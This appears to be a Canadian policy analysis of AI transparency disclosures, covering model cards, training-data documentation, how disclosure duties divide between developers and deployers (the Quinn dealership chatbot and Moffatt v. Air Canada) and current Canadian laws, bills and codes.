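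ISED's last complaint, about technical complexity, applies mainly to the largest developers. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer who routinely reads such cards admitted to skipping parts of it. Most cards are too short instead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. Still, a 319-page card with a clear summary could serve the public better than 238 words of jargon. OpenAI's short overview attempts such a summary, but most people won't understand a phrase like "Pareto improvement" in it.

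### Whether a standard template would help

Supporters of the templates that ISED mentioned expect them to make documents easier to produce, read and compare, and they can point to those 97 names for the same section. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 fields that every important model should report, including its intended use, the exact names of the main tests, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would publish these fields in a machine-readable form, so that a regulator or a consumer group could compare hundreds of models automatically. The proposal leaves room for existing model and system cards alongside the core fields, because a completely new format would add another standard to the many that already exist. *Blueprints of Trust* also favours standardizing model cards across developers.

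Test results can be partly standardized without the developers' cooperation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common way of presenting them, and by June 2026 the project had gathered 101,955 results covering 5,816 models. Much of the data came from public leaderboards and testing software. The collection overrepresents English-language tests and leading models, so it would be less useful to a Quebec company than its size implies.

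The case for caution is that readers want different things. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations to help companies decide which AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities to disclose in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) use the draft to argue that companies should first decide who will read a report and what decision it will inform. Test scores may help a customer or a researcher, but they mean little to most investors, who want to know where the company's risks are concentrated and who is responsible for them. Wallace works for the Partnership and Allison-Hope consults for it, so they are not neutral about the recommendations.

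Their article sometimes comes closer to supporting templates than its title suggests. They want standardized topics and formats, consistent methods from year to year and regular publication, as in financial reporting, but they reject the idea that a single report could satisfy everyone. ISED could accept both points by supporting a common format for each type of document, with one for consumers and another for businesses that build on a model.

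A template can require a heading without ensuring that the text under it is useful. Google's card for its robotics model has a heading for known limitations, but the text beneath it refers the reader to another card. A shared heading can also make different measurements look alike. For example, a box for "hallucination rate" could have held either of the two very different figures for GPT-6 Astra. To make the numbers comparable, the template would have to specify the questions, settings and formula, and someone would have to update it as models became too capable for the test. Opponents of rigid formats have this difficulty in mind. It is serious for capabilities, but much less so for facts such as a model's version, its training cut-off date and whether it can search. A short template limited to these facts would be quick and easy to fill in correctly.

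### Training data

ISED calls transparency about training data "far less developed" than the rest, and the Index supports this. Eight of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, satisfied none of the five indicators on data properties. They did not disclose the data's size, its mix of languages or subjects, or enough detail to recreate it, and they gave no third party direct access to it. The other five companies disclosed the size. Based on the scores, at most two could have disclosed the mix of languages. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported on many licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

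Companies that let anyone download their models do not necessarily disclose more about them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Some groups do disclose more, including a public consortium in Switzerland that, according to Mozilla, trained a national model and released it along with the data and training code.

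People who want this information need different amounts of detail. Someone worried that a developer used their medical posts from an old forum wants to know about those particular posts, and a novelist may want to know whether a developer copied one of her books. Neither would learn much from a statement that the data included "publicly available web pages". An auditor looking for bias needs to know which groups of people the data covers, and might need to examine samples. The software company could manage with a summary showing, for example, how much of the data was in French or came from accounting documents.

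Canadian groups raised these issues before the 2026 consultation, in submissions to the Government of Canada's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether AI developers should have to keep records of the copyrighted works they train on. The Fédération professionnelle des journalistes du Québec, which represents about 1,600 journalists, wanted training data to be traceable to its sources. It mainly wanted news organizations to be paid for their work, but it also argued that readers could better judge the quality of AI-generated content if they knew where the data came from.

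The second argument connects training data to a system's limits. A model trained on little French, or little Canadian tax law, is likely to be weaker at it. But a description of the data is only a rough guide to performance, because developers train models in several stages and models transfer some skills between languages. The software company would learn more from testing the model on a hundred French invoices than from reading that 3% of the training data was French.

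Test scores are hard to interpret without information about training data. If the questions in a test, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a model may have memorized the answers, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new questions. Researchers call this train-test overlap. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed it, although nearly all of them published test scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a high score is due to ability and how much to memorization, which weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest part of the documents.

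Documenting training data is difficult in practice. In its submission on copyright, the Entertainment Software Association of Canada, which represents video game companies, pointed out that training material can include millions or billions of items and that keeping records on this scale becomes onerous. It added that a company building on someone else's model or open-source software may be several steps removed from whoever collected the data. It also argued that a developer training on its own or licensed works for internal use should not have to disclose anything, since copyright owners would have no rights to enforce. The association has an interest in light rules, but its first two points are true regardless.

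The data also comes from many places. Developers copy web pages, download public datasets, buy licences, reuse their customers' conversations and pay people to write examples, then filter and rework the results. *MetaGAI* (2026) notes that research papers tend to describe datasets sparsely, as an afterthought. When the project asked AI models to write documentation from such papers, every model did worse at describing datasets than models. This is only modest evidence that the papers lack the details, because giving one of the models more source material barely helped.

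Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing what they trained on, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Developers also treat this data as a trade secret.

The difficulty of listing every item does not explain why a company would withhold the approximate size of its data or the languages in it. The Index's researchers accounted for scale by asking for only the five largest sources of each type. They also generally gave credit to developers that said a contract prevented them from disclosing something. IBM satisfied every data indicator, so this much disclosure is possible, although its model was fairly small and cost an estimated $10 million to build. The developer of a much larger model would have more to document, but it would also have far more money to spend on the work.

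Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, may be the hardest to trace. A developer can record which model generated the data and why, but usually can't say what that model was trained on unless that model's developer disclosed it. Only seven of the thirteen companies in the Index disclosed which other models their own models derived from or depended on.

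## What developers and deployers could each be asked to disclose

ISED asks who is best placed to provide what information. Usually, it is the company that made the decision or ran the test being described. A developer knows how it trained the model, how the model performed in tests, and which failures have already turned up. A deployer knows what the product is for, which records it can open, what it may do without approval, and whether an employee reviews its work.

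Neither the developer nor the deployer can easily make the other's disclosures. The developer of the model behind a bakery's invoicing assistant doesn't know whether the assistant may send an invoice before the baker has seen it. The deployer, the software company that sells the assistant, knows this but can't tell whether the model learned about sales tax from government guides or old forum posts unless the developer discloses it.

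Knowledge of failures is more spread out. In discussing AI incidents, ISED notes that the organization running a system often sees a failure first, while the developer may be better able to find the cause and fix it in every product that uses the model. If five software companies each notice that a model swaps the day and month in French dates, each may blame its own product until the developer hears from all of them. A good list of known failure modes therefore depends partly on what deployers report to the developer.

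Companies all along the value chain have asked the government to divide the duties clearly, but they are less likely to agree on who should carry more of them. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, wanted Canada to separate developers' responsibilities from deployers' and to put the emphasis on deployers. The Canadian Bankers Association, whose members would often be deployers, asked for "an unambiguous set of distinctions" in its brief on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that never passed. Cohere, which develops models, wanted that bill tailored to the different roles in the chain. The case of Quinn, the dealership chatbot, gives some support to CCIA's emphasis, because the deployer had all the important facts.

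### Quinn's offer

In May 2026, Quinn texted a Toronto man who had asked BMW Toronto to buy back a 2021 BMW X3 it had sold him, which now needed major repairs. Quinn offered $27,162.79, and the man asked for $28,500. Quinn said the dealership would consider it and booked a meeting to complete the sale. The man learned that Quinn was a chatbot only when a sales consultant phoned to replace the offer with one of at most $20,000. The dealership returned to the original price after CBC News contacted it.

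That price was exactly what the man still owed on the car. According to Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, the sales manager explained that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to take the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay. (The $5,000 in the headline is in US dollars.)

A notice that Quinn was an AI system would probably have helped a little. The man said he felt embarrassed and angry at having negotiated with a bot, and he might have asked a person to confirm the price. But the notice would not have told him whether the offer was binding. Airlines' booking sites sell tickets with no employee involved, and customers rightly expect the airline to honour the price on the screen.

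A model card would have helped even less, because each dealership decides what its chatbot is authorized to promise. Another dealership could use the same model and let it make firm offers of up to $15,000.

One sentence from the dealership would have covered it: "Quinn can answer questions and book appointments, but only a salesperson can make an offer."

The dealership may not have been able to write that sentence in May, because it may not have decided what the chatbot was allowed to do. In Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), editor Todd Phillips writes that the dealership had apparently let the system communicate a firm offer without an adequate human check. He thinks that limits on the system's authority, approval thresholds, disclosure to customers and a procedure for passing cases to employees could likely have prevented the error. He would let a chatbot answer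 routine questions with little oversight, but would require human approval before it made a binding offer, approved credit or changed a contract. A duty to disclose a chatbot's authority might help simply by making the deployer decide what that authority is.

Once a deployer has decided on a limit, it can often build it into the product. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that BMW Toronto is changing its procedures so that only employees present buyback offers and customers know when they are dealing with AI. The restriction on offers protects customers better because it works even if they never read a notice.

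A lawyer and a dealers' association disagreed about whether the man had a deal. The lawyer, whom CBC News consulted, thought it reasonable to believe he did, because the chatbot had told him "let's lock it in today at 3:30." The UCDA, an Ontario association of used-car dealers, argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that there was no enforceable contract, because the man rejected the offer by asking for more money and the dealership withdrew it before he could accept. The association adds that nobody had signed a written contract, and that Ontario's vehicle sales regulator, OMVIC, registers human salespeople but has no provision for chatbots. The association speaks for dealers, but its point about the counteroffer is a standard one. No court ruled on the question, and a customer could hardly be expected to resolve it by text message.

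### Moffatt v. Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did rule on an earlier chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

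Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. It also found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to be accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

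The correct policy was already public, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the page that contradicted the answer. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. This suggests that a deployer has to state a limit where the customer is making the decision, and that publishing it elsewhere is not enough.

The tribunal also decided Moffatt's case against Air Canada without needing to know how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's nature, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the decision, observes that it is unclear whether it used AI. Because Air Canada was best placed to provide the price of a bereavement fare but offered no evidence of it, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. The ruling is a narrow one about evidence, but its reasoning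 would suit ISED's question well, because a company that withholds information should not benefit from the gap.

The decision has limited weight because a small-claims tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts. Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), considers the decision an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. ISED says only that emerging case law suggests deployers can be liable when their systems malfunction.

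Liability gives deployers a reason to describe their chatbots' limits, but also a reason to disclaim everything. A notice that "nothing this assistant says is binding" might weaken a claim like Moffatt's, which depended on reasonable reliance, and it would not tell customers which answers to trust. ISED notes that some businesses already hold users responsible when AI agents go wrong. Canadian HR Reporter traces this to a major retailer that, according to an April 2026 report, warned customers they would be liable for its shopping agent's mistaken purchases. The warning is honest, and customers are better off knowing, but it moves the loss to them without making the mistakes easier to avoid. If the government asks deployers to disclose what a system is permitted to do, it should ask them to list the system's specific permissions and not accept a blanket disclaimer instead.

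### What a notice might contain

ISED suggests that telling people they are dealing with AI may not be enough, and that a meaningful notice might also need to explain the system's role, what it is designed to do, whether and how it uses personal information, and what human oversight there is. ISED suggests this in its discussion of interactions with AI, not in the part on capabilities and limitations. But all four items describe a particular product, and a deployer could supply them without waiting for the model's developer.

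A notice for Quinn could have read: "I'm an automated assistant. I collect details about your car and book appointments. I can see your loan balance. A salesperson sets every price." The last sentence describes human oversight and also shows the customer what Quinn may promise. ISED doesn't list authority as a separate item, but elsewhere in the paper it complains that users learn little about what a system is authorized to do from labels such as "virtual assistant", and it mentions disclosing the actions an AI agent can take. Authority should probably be a separate item, because a company can truthfully say that employees oversee its chatbot when they only read a sample of conversations a week later.

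Not every product needs such a notice. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* favours a proportionate, risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI. Under that approach, very little disclosure could be enough for a chatbot that gives a store's opening hours, but more would be needed for one that can commit its owner or a customer to spending money.

### A bank's assistant

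A bank's assistant needs both kinds of disclosure. Suppose a Canadian bank uses another company's model to build an assistant for its mobile app. The assistant answers questions about fees and can move money between a customer's accounts. The bank is the deployer and, because it pays the developer for the model, also the business buyer.

In the table, "named" means ISED mentions this kind of information somewhere in its discussion paper, and "inferred" means it follows from how such a product works. ISED leaves the form of disclosure mostly open, so most of the forms are inferred too.

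| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it, and in what form | Named or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's role and purpose | Bank | Public: opening notice | Named |
| Use of personal information | Bank, and the developer if it receives the data | Public: opening notice with a link to details. Regulator: records on request | Named |
| Human oversight | Bank | Public: opening notice. Regulator: written procedure | Named |
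| What the assistant may do or promise | Bank | Public: opening notice, repeated before a transfer. Regulator: list of permissions and log of actions | Named |
| Whether the bank will stand behind a wrong answer | Bank | Public: plain sentence in the notice | Named |
| Date of the fee schedule it consults | Bank | Public: beside each answer about fees | Inferred |
| Error rate on the bank's own tasks, in English and French | Bank | Public: one-sentence summary. Regulator and researcher: test report | Inferred |
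| Training cut-off date | Developer | Business buyer: model card. Public: short warning if the assistant answers without looking anything up | Named |
| Known failure modes | Developer for the model, bank for the assistant | Business buyer: technical document. Researcher: results and test methods | Named |
| Security vulnerabilities | Developer for the model, bank for the assistant | Business buyer and regulator: confidential report. Public and researcher: account after the repair | Named |
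| Changes to the model | Developer | Business buyer: advance notice with new test results | Inferred |
| Training data | Developer | Public, including rightsholders: summary of sources. Researcher: detailed documentation | Named |
| Which company made which decisions about the system | Both | Regulator: shared record | Named |
| Patterns of use and harm | Both | Researcher: aggregate data | Named |

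Most of the information a customer needs comes from the bank. Training data is the main exception, and the people who want to know about it, such as novelists, may not be customers.

The error rates in the table would probably be the hardest item to get disclosed. Only the bank can test the finished assistant on questions about the bank's own fees, and it has little reason to publish the result first, because customers might compare its 3% error rate with a rival that publishes no figure. The bank might be more willing to give the report to a regulator. That would count as transparency under ISED's broad definition, but customers still wouldn't know how often the assistant is wrong.

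Secrecy is easier to defend for some rows than for others. In its brief on the failed bill, the Canadian Bankers Association asked for exceptions so that no organization would have to disclose proprietary or sensitive information, and it warned that broad disclosure of risks and safeguards could cause avoidable harm. This is a good argument for withholding details of an unrepaired vulnerability, which a thief could use, but a poor one for withholding what the assistant may promise, since customers will discover that anyway, in the worst case as the man with the BMW did.

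The bank can make its disclosures only if the developer makes its own. Miller Thomson tells clients that more information about the AI products they buy could help them with due diligence and risk assessment. A large bank can insist on this information in a contract, but the software company behind the bakery's assistant may have to accept whatever the developer publishes. This is one argument for legally requiring developers to inform the companies that build on their models, as the European Union has done.

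Geist wants Parliament to go further and require AI companies to publish their safety and escalation policies, the works in their training data, and annual reports on demands from governments and police for user data. A bank that runs an assistant on a model it bought could not supply the policies or list the works. Who could report the demands for user data depends on who stores the assistant's conversations, which could be the bank, the developer or both.

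### Models that anyone can modify

Dividing disclosure between developers and deployers works less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and usually modify. The original developer can describe the model's training data and the tests it had run by the day of release, but it can't know who will use the model or how they will change it first.

A workable rule would have each company describe what it changed and refer to the original documents for the rest. A company that trained the model further on medical records would document the new data and repeat the tests that the change might affect. A company that only ran the model for others would publish its settings. Artificial Analysis compared services running the same open model and found that these settings matter a great deal.

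A developer's original documents become less reliable with each change to the model. Further training can weaken safeguards, so the developer's safety results may not apply to a version that someone else has altered. Hobbyists are unlikely to repeat expensive tests, and fraudsters won't publish anything. The last identifiable company before the public will often be the deployer. It can test the version it uses, and more thoroughly than if it had access only through another company's service. It can't reliably identify the training data from the finished model, so if the original developer doesn't disclose the sources, probably nobody will.

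Sometimes there is no separate deployer either. ISED mentions OpenClaw, an open-source platform that lets almost anyone download and adapt an AI agent. A person who does this and gives the agent access to an email account and a credit card chooses its permissions and is in a sense both the deployer and the user. A warning would be useful only in the software itself, when it asks for that access.

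### Developers with no office in Canada

ISED doesn't discuss developers that have no Canadian office, although many Canadian products run on foreign companies' models. The government could place the duties on Canadian deployers and let them obtain the documents by contract. This would suit the bank, which has a contract and some bargaining power. It wouldn't help a person who uses a foreign company's chatbot directly, because no Canadian company is involved. A deployer that downloaded a free model may also never have dealt with its developer.

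Alternatively, a law could apply to any developer that offers its product to people in Canada, wherever its office is. It would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country. More developers would probably cooperate if Canada requested documents they already prepare for other jurisdictions, because this would add little work.

A law that applied only to companies with a Canadian presence would be easier to enforce but rather perverse, because Toronto-based Cohere would have to publish information that a foreign competitor selling to the same customers could withhold. CCIA has the opposite concern, that Canada could put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage. A duty based on where the customers are would meet both objections, at least in principle.

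### Companies with more than one role

A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model has nearly all the relevant information, so it can't blame a supplier for gaps in its disclosure. It may still publish a long document about the model and say little about the product. It should have to disclose information as both a developer and a deployer, and its disclosures as a deployer should cover what the chatbot can do in a customer's account as well as how the model scored in tests.

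It is harder to decide who should disclose what when customers configure a product themselves. Suppose the baker connects the software company's invoicing assistant to her bank account and switches on automatic payments. ISED would call her a user, yet she has decided what the assistant may do, and only she can tell her suppliers that software approves their payments. BSA, a software industry group, complained of a similar problem in the EU's draft transparency guidelines, which it said created uncertainty for providers whose business customers deploy and customize their platforms. According to ISED's *What we heard*, a summary of an earlier Canadian consultation on the voluntary code for generative AI, a number of participants found the line between "deployers" and "operators" unclear.

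It would help to assign each disclosure duty to whoever made the relevant decision, rather than by the labels "developer" and "deployer". The software company would disclose what the assistant can do and how it behaves by default, and the baker would be responsible for disclosing the permissions she had switched on. For a business of her size, one line at the bottom of an email should be enough.

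Some businesses won't know that they have a decision to disclose. Phillips expects AI to reach dealerships mostly as new features in software they already use, often without a large AI label. An update to a dealership's customer-messaging system could then make it a deployer. The dealership couldn't tell anyone else until its software supplier told it that the update included AI and what the new feature could say to customers.

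## What Canadian rules and codes already ask for

No Canadian law in force requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to tell the public what the model can do or where it fails. The federal government asked companies for this information in a voluntary code in 2023. A government bill that would have required some of it died in January 2025, and the two bills the government introduced in June 2026 deal mostly with other problems. The most detailed Canadian duty to describe AI systems publicly applies to the government itself.

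| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who is bound | What they must disclose | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | In effect since 2023 | Companies that sign | Capabilities and limitations of publicly available systems | No penalty |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Died in January 2025 | Suppliers and operators of "high-impact" systems | Plain-language description | Fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue |
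| Bill C-36 | Before the House of Commons | Organizations that handle personal information | Use of automated decision systems, with explanations of decisions | Penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue |
| Bill C-34 | In committee | Operators of large chatbot services | Measures against listed harms | Compliance orders and financial penalties |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy act | In force | Businesses that make fully automated decisions about people | Reasons for a decision, on request | Penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of global revenue |
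| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force | Federal departments | Impact assessment, and more for high-impact systems | Internal government measures |

### The Code and its guide

ISED (2023) published the Code in September 2023 for advanced generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* describes it as a bridge to regulations under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then before Parliament. Which of the Code's eighteen measures apply to a signatory depends on whether it develops or manages the system (a manager is roughly what ISED now calls a deployer) and whether the public can use the system.

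The Code's measure on capabilities and limitations reads, in full, "Publish information on capabilities and limitations of the system." This measure and the one on describing the types of training data apply only to developers of systems available for public use. A developer that supplies a system only to selected businesses does not have to publish either kind of information, but it should still give the companies that build on its system guidance on appropriate use. Under the Code, every developer should also measure its model against recognized benchmarks, but does not have to publish the scores.

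ISED did not define "information", so a developer could claim to comply by posting "AI can make mistakes" or by publishing a 319-page system card. Under the Code's general aim, signatories are supposed to publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether the company has dealt with the risks. A one-line disclaimer would not meet that aim, but the Code does not make anyone responsible for judging whether signatories meet it.

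The Code has no measure for managers on capabilities and limitations. ISED partly filled this gap with its *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, which the government released on March 6, 2025, according to the National Law Review. The guide suggests "free and accessible information to users about the nature and capabilities of AI systems". It separately recommends "transparency regarding the capabilities, risks, and limitations of the system", and an explanation of how the company expects people to use it. ISED added these suggestions to a measure about identifying chatbots that people could mistake for humans. A dealership that followed them would have told Quinn's customer that he was texting with software. It could still have failed to say whether Quinn had authority to buy his car, because ISED did not list authority among the things to explain.

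The guide may be more useful to businesses when they buy AI systems. ISED suggests that they require vendors to supply "comprehensive documentation on system development, testing methodologies, and known limitations", and that they retest a system after significant updates. A company too small to negotiate for the documentation could still retest the system.

### Who signed, and whether they comply

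By June 2026, the Code had 46 signatories. ISED had named ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and Llama as good examples of the systems the Code should cover. None of the four companies behind these systems has signed, nor have Anthropic and Microsoft.

The signatories include Cohere and IBM, which develop language models. They also include CIBC, Mastercard, several research institutes, CNIB (a charity for blind people), and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers. Many of these organizations are more likely to use generative AI than to develop a system for the public, so the line about capabilities and limitations probably does not apply to them.

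There is little evidence of whether signatories comply. The Code does not require them to report on their progress, and ISED calls it "voluntary and not enforceable". The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides indirect evidence on two signatories. IBM received the top score, while Cohere declined to report. But IBM might have disclosed just as much without the Code, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish model or system cards even though they did not sign. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a company's signature about how much it discloses.

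Mark Schaan, a senior federal official, was more positive in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. He told members of Parliament that the Code "provides assurances to the market" about matters such as transparency and testing. The Code may help a well-meaning company decide what to do, but it is a weak assurance to customers because they cannot tell whether a signatory kept its promises.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

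The government introduced the Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which was mainly a privacy bill. Section 11 would have required anyone who made a "high-impact" AI system available to publish a plain-language description of it on a public website. The description had to explain:

- how the supplier intended people to use the system
- what content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it was meant to produce
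- what the supplier had done to reduce the risk of harm or biased output.

Whoever operated the system would have had to publish a second description, covering how they actually used it and what it produced. ISED's 2026 paper makes a similar distinction between developers and deployers. The public could have compared the two accounts. If a vendor described its résumé-screening tool as an aid for recruiters and an employer described using it to reject people automatically, a job applicant could have noticed the difference.

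Section 11 did not mention limitations or error rates, although regulations could have added requirements. The vendor could have complied by explaining that its tool ranks applicants and that it had tested for bias, without revealing how often the tool ranks a qualified person near the bottom.

The more basic problem was that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations, so nobody could tell which systems it covered. In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, acknowledged this in a package of amendments he sent to the House of Commons industry committee (ISED, 2023). He wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. Some critics wanted the law to consider effects on human rights and society, and others worried about overlap with existing rules or objected that the bill did not cover the government's own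 use of AI. Critics also disliked that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would enforce the law against it.

The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use, which cabinet could change by regulation:

1. decisions about employment
2. decisions about whether to provide people with services, which services come first and what they cost
3. the use of biometric information to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind
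4. moderating and ranking online content
5. health care and emergency services
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies
7. assistance to police.

This would have settled many cases. It would have covered the résumé tool and software that triages patients in an emergency ward. Medical devices would have been excluded because Health Canada already assesses them before sale. The bakery's invoicing assistant would almost certainly have been excluded too, since it isn't used to make decisions about anyone's job, health or access to services.

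A general-purpose chatbot is hard to classify by use, so the government proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems. These included a plain-language description of the system's capabilities and limitations, which would have to be published if the public could use the system. No other federal proposal has come as close to a legal duty to disclose the information in ISED's third area. If a company substantially modified someone else's system, the amendments would also have made whoever controlled the changes responsible for keeping the system in compliance.

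Parliament never voted on the amended version. The bill passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, in April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). It was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished government bills, and a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG (2026) shows that C-27 died that day.

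Privacy, human rights and consumer laws apply to AI in Canada, and already did when Champagne warned in his letter that without the Act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". His warning was overstated, but he has been right so far about public descriptions of AI systems. When the government brought back the privacy part of C-27 in 2026, the new bill contained no equivalent of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out.

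### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

The new bill, C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, was introduced on June 15, 2026. It would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA, the federal law that now governs how businesses handle personal information. In July, the Parliament of Canada's official page on the bill's progress, *C-36* (2026), listed it at second reading and not yet debated. On September 19, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill's fate would depend on the fall session.

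Organizations would have to disclose their use of automated decision systems, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Section 63 deals with explanations and human review. Gowling WLG says the definition of these systems is broad enough to include simple rules and regression analysis, a standard statistical method. ISED's summary is narrower in one respect, because it refers to how the systems use personal information to make "significant decisions".

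If a bank's software turned down a loan application, the applicant could ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. This would help someone who never chose to use the system and may not have known it existed.

The bill would do much less for someone who asks the same bank's chatbot about fees and gets a wrong answer, because the chatbot has made no decision about the customer that the bank could explain. Even the loan applicant would learn only about one decision, not how often the system makes mistakes. For example, a bank could truthfully say it refused a loan because of a short credit history without revealing that its software misjudges newcomers to Canada twice as often as other people.

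### Bill C-34 and chatbots

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, deals more directly with the products most people know. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls the restriction on social media accounts for people under 16 the bill's centrepiece, but the bill also has a division on chatbots.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as one that is publicly accessible in Canada, responds in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. General-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT probably meet this definition, since people already use them in these ways. The bill's duties would apply only to services with a "significant number of users", which cabinet would set by regulation, and to smaller ones that cabinet designates as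 posing a significant risk of harm. Quinn would almost certainly have been too small to meet the user threshold.

Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human, manipulates people into emotional dependence, or encourages suicide or violence. They would also have to publish "accessible and easy to use" user guidelines that describe their measures against these and other listed harms. A parent could find out what a company does when a teenager mentions self-harm. The guidelines would not have to explain how often the chatbot gets facts wrong, when its training data ends, or which tasks it does badly.

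The bill would also do little about the fictitious court cases in ISED's case study. Its harmful behaviours include posing as a lawyer or other licensed professional and relying on that deception to give advice, but a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI and then invents a precedent has not posed as anyone. A false citation is also not "harmful content", which the bill limits to seven categories such as incitement to violence and content used to bully a child.

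The digital safety plans may be more informative. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, would require every regulated service to publish one on how it has met its obligations. A social media service's plan would have to include the company's own assessment of the risks and of how well its measures work, although the public version could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. If the plans for chatbots are similar, Canadians would have a legal right to read something about where a chatbot's safeguards fail, but the information would come from the company itself and cover only the harms included in the bill.

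None of this will happen soon. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. On December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The bill also depends on a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist yet. One Conservative MP, citing the government's estimates, told the House it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and have it make rules or give guidance.

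The committee could still add a duty to publish a chatbot's limitations, but this seems unlikely. The main disputes have been about the age restriction and the definition of hate speech, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the minister, whose party has a majority, to decide which amendments succeed.

### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec already has a version of what C-36 proposes. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy act has required a business to tell people when it uses their personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. On request, the business must also explain the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it, and must let the person present their case to an employee who can review it.

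This requires information about how a system works, but only as it affected one person. The right also does not apply if an employee makes the final decision, even if that employee nearly always accepts the software's recommendation.

Ontario requires employers to disclose that they use AI to screen, assess or select job applicants, but not how the AI does this or how well. For the public sector, Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act provides for accountability frameworks and public information about the use of AI. It leaves the details to regulations, so the Act alone does not guarantee that the public will learn any particular fact about a system.

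### The federal government's own systems

Federal departments have for years published descriptions of some of their AI systems under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them, such as who gets a benefit or a visa.

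Before putting a system into use, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data, the decisions involved and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the department publishes the results on the government's open data website. At the two highest levels, the department must also publish a plain-language account of how the system's components work, how they support the decision, what reviews or audits found, and what data the developers used to train the system.

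Canada's immigration department, for example, has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications submitted from abroad. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer still decides whether the person may enter Canada. An applicant can therefore find out exactly what the system has authority to do, which is what BMW Toronto's customer needed to know.

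In November 2025, the government added a public register of AI systems in federal institutions, which opened with more than 400 entries. It covers more systems than the Directive because it includes tools that make no decisions about anyone, such as those that translate or summarize documents. Each entry briefly describes things like what the system does, who built it and whether it uses personal information. The register is useful for finding out which systems exist, but its entries usually don't include details such as how often a translation tool gets a sentence wrong.

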